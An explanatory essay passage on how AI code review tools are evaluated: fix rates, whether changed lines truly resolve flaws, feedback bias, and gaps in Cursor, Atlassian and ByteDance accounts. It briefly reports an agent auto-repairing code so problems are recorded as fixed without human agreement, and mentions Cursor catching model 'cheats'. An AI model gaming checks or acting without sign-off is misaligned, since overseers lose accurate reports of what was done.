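Whether programmers fix a finding depends heavily on convenience. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues cite figures from Facebook's own checking tool. Programmers there fixed about 20% of findings that arrived through an issue tracker, but over 70% when the same findings appeared during code review. At Amazon, where Luo and colleagues work, programmers usually remove passwords written into code, which is easy to do. They replace weak encryption much less often, because other programs may depend on it.

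A changed line may also leave the flaw in place. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. A programmer reformats the line, and a tool marks the comment as outdated although the flaw remains. A later change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Another fixes both, and then an edit elsewhere in the program lets zero through again. Alenezi built artificial histories of this kind for 441 problems in small programs. When a problem was still present, a rule based on changed lines wrongly called it resolved 72.9% of the time. The histories were designed to include such cases, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in real projects.

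Code changes are harder to interpret when an AI agent may have made them. Kleene repairs code itself in its automatic mode, which accounted for 273 of 942 sessions. The database then records the problem as fixed, even if no programmer agreed that it was a problem.

Testing each new version of the code gives better evidence. Alenezi wrote tests from the review comments alone and reran them whenever relevant code changed. In 13% of cases, the tests wrongly marked a problem as resolved. They detected 88.3% of the problems that came back, while a method that stopped checking after the first success detected none.

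Luo and colleagues measured a slower outcome, whether programmers later avoided the same mistake. One of Amazon's rules warned 246 programmers about files left open, and 142 of them fixed the problem during the same review. Of the 62 who later wrote similar code, 48 got it right without a warning. The study has no comparison group of programmers who never saw the warning, so some of the 48 might have got it right anyway. But it shows how feedback can become biased over time, because programmers who accept a rule stop triggering it and those who reject it supply a growing share of the reactions. A developer that kept training on these reactions could conclude that a useful rule had become a bad one.

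### What company accounts leave out

Cursor and OpenAI used A/B tests to compare users' reactions, but neither reports checking those reactions against cases with known answers. Atlassian's productivity figures have a similar limitation. Code changes with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, compared with 20.73 hours for those without, and received an average of 2.87 human comments instead of 4.45. Atlassian counts both differences as benefits, but without knowing how many flaws each group contained, readers can't tell whether people had less to correct or were checking less carefully.

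ByteDance's daily checks measure the accuracy of its system's comments, but not how many flaws the system misses. Sun and colleagues explain that finding every flaw would take too much work, and that some appear only after long use. They did run one test on 1,397 cases with known answers. Adding the filter that removes doubtful comments raised the accuracy of comments about code defects from 53.9% to 68.9%, but reduced the share of known defects that the system found from 43.7% to 33.8%. ByteDance's programmers would have seen fewer mistaken comments, with no way to tell that the system was missing more defects.

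Companies can describe only the failures they discover, and they choose which of those to publish. Cursor reported two cheats that it had caught and corrected. If a model had stopped doing something that nobody was counting, that failure would not appear in a report like Cursor's.

Controlled experiments could provide better evidence. In March 2026, Atlassian ran one on customers' code, with 15,616 runs in four groups. A similar experiment on code with known flaws, some cheap to fix and some costly, could show whether a new version had started leaving out the costly ones.
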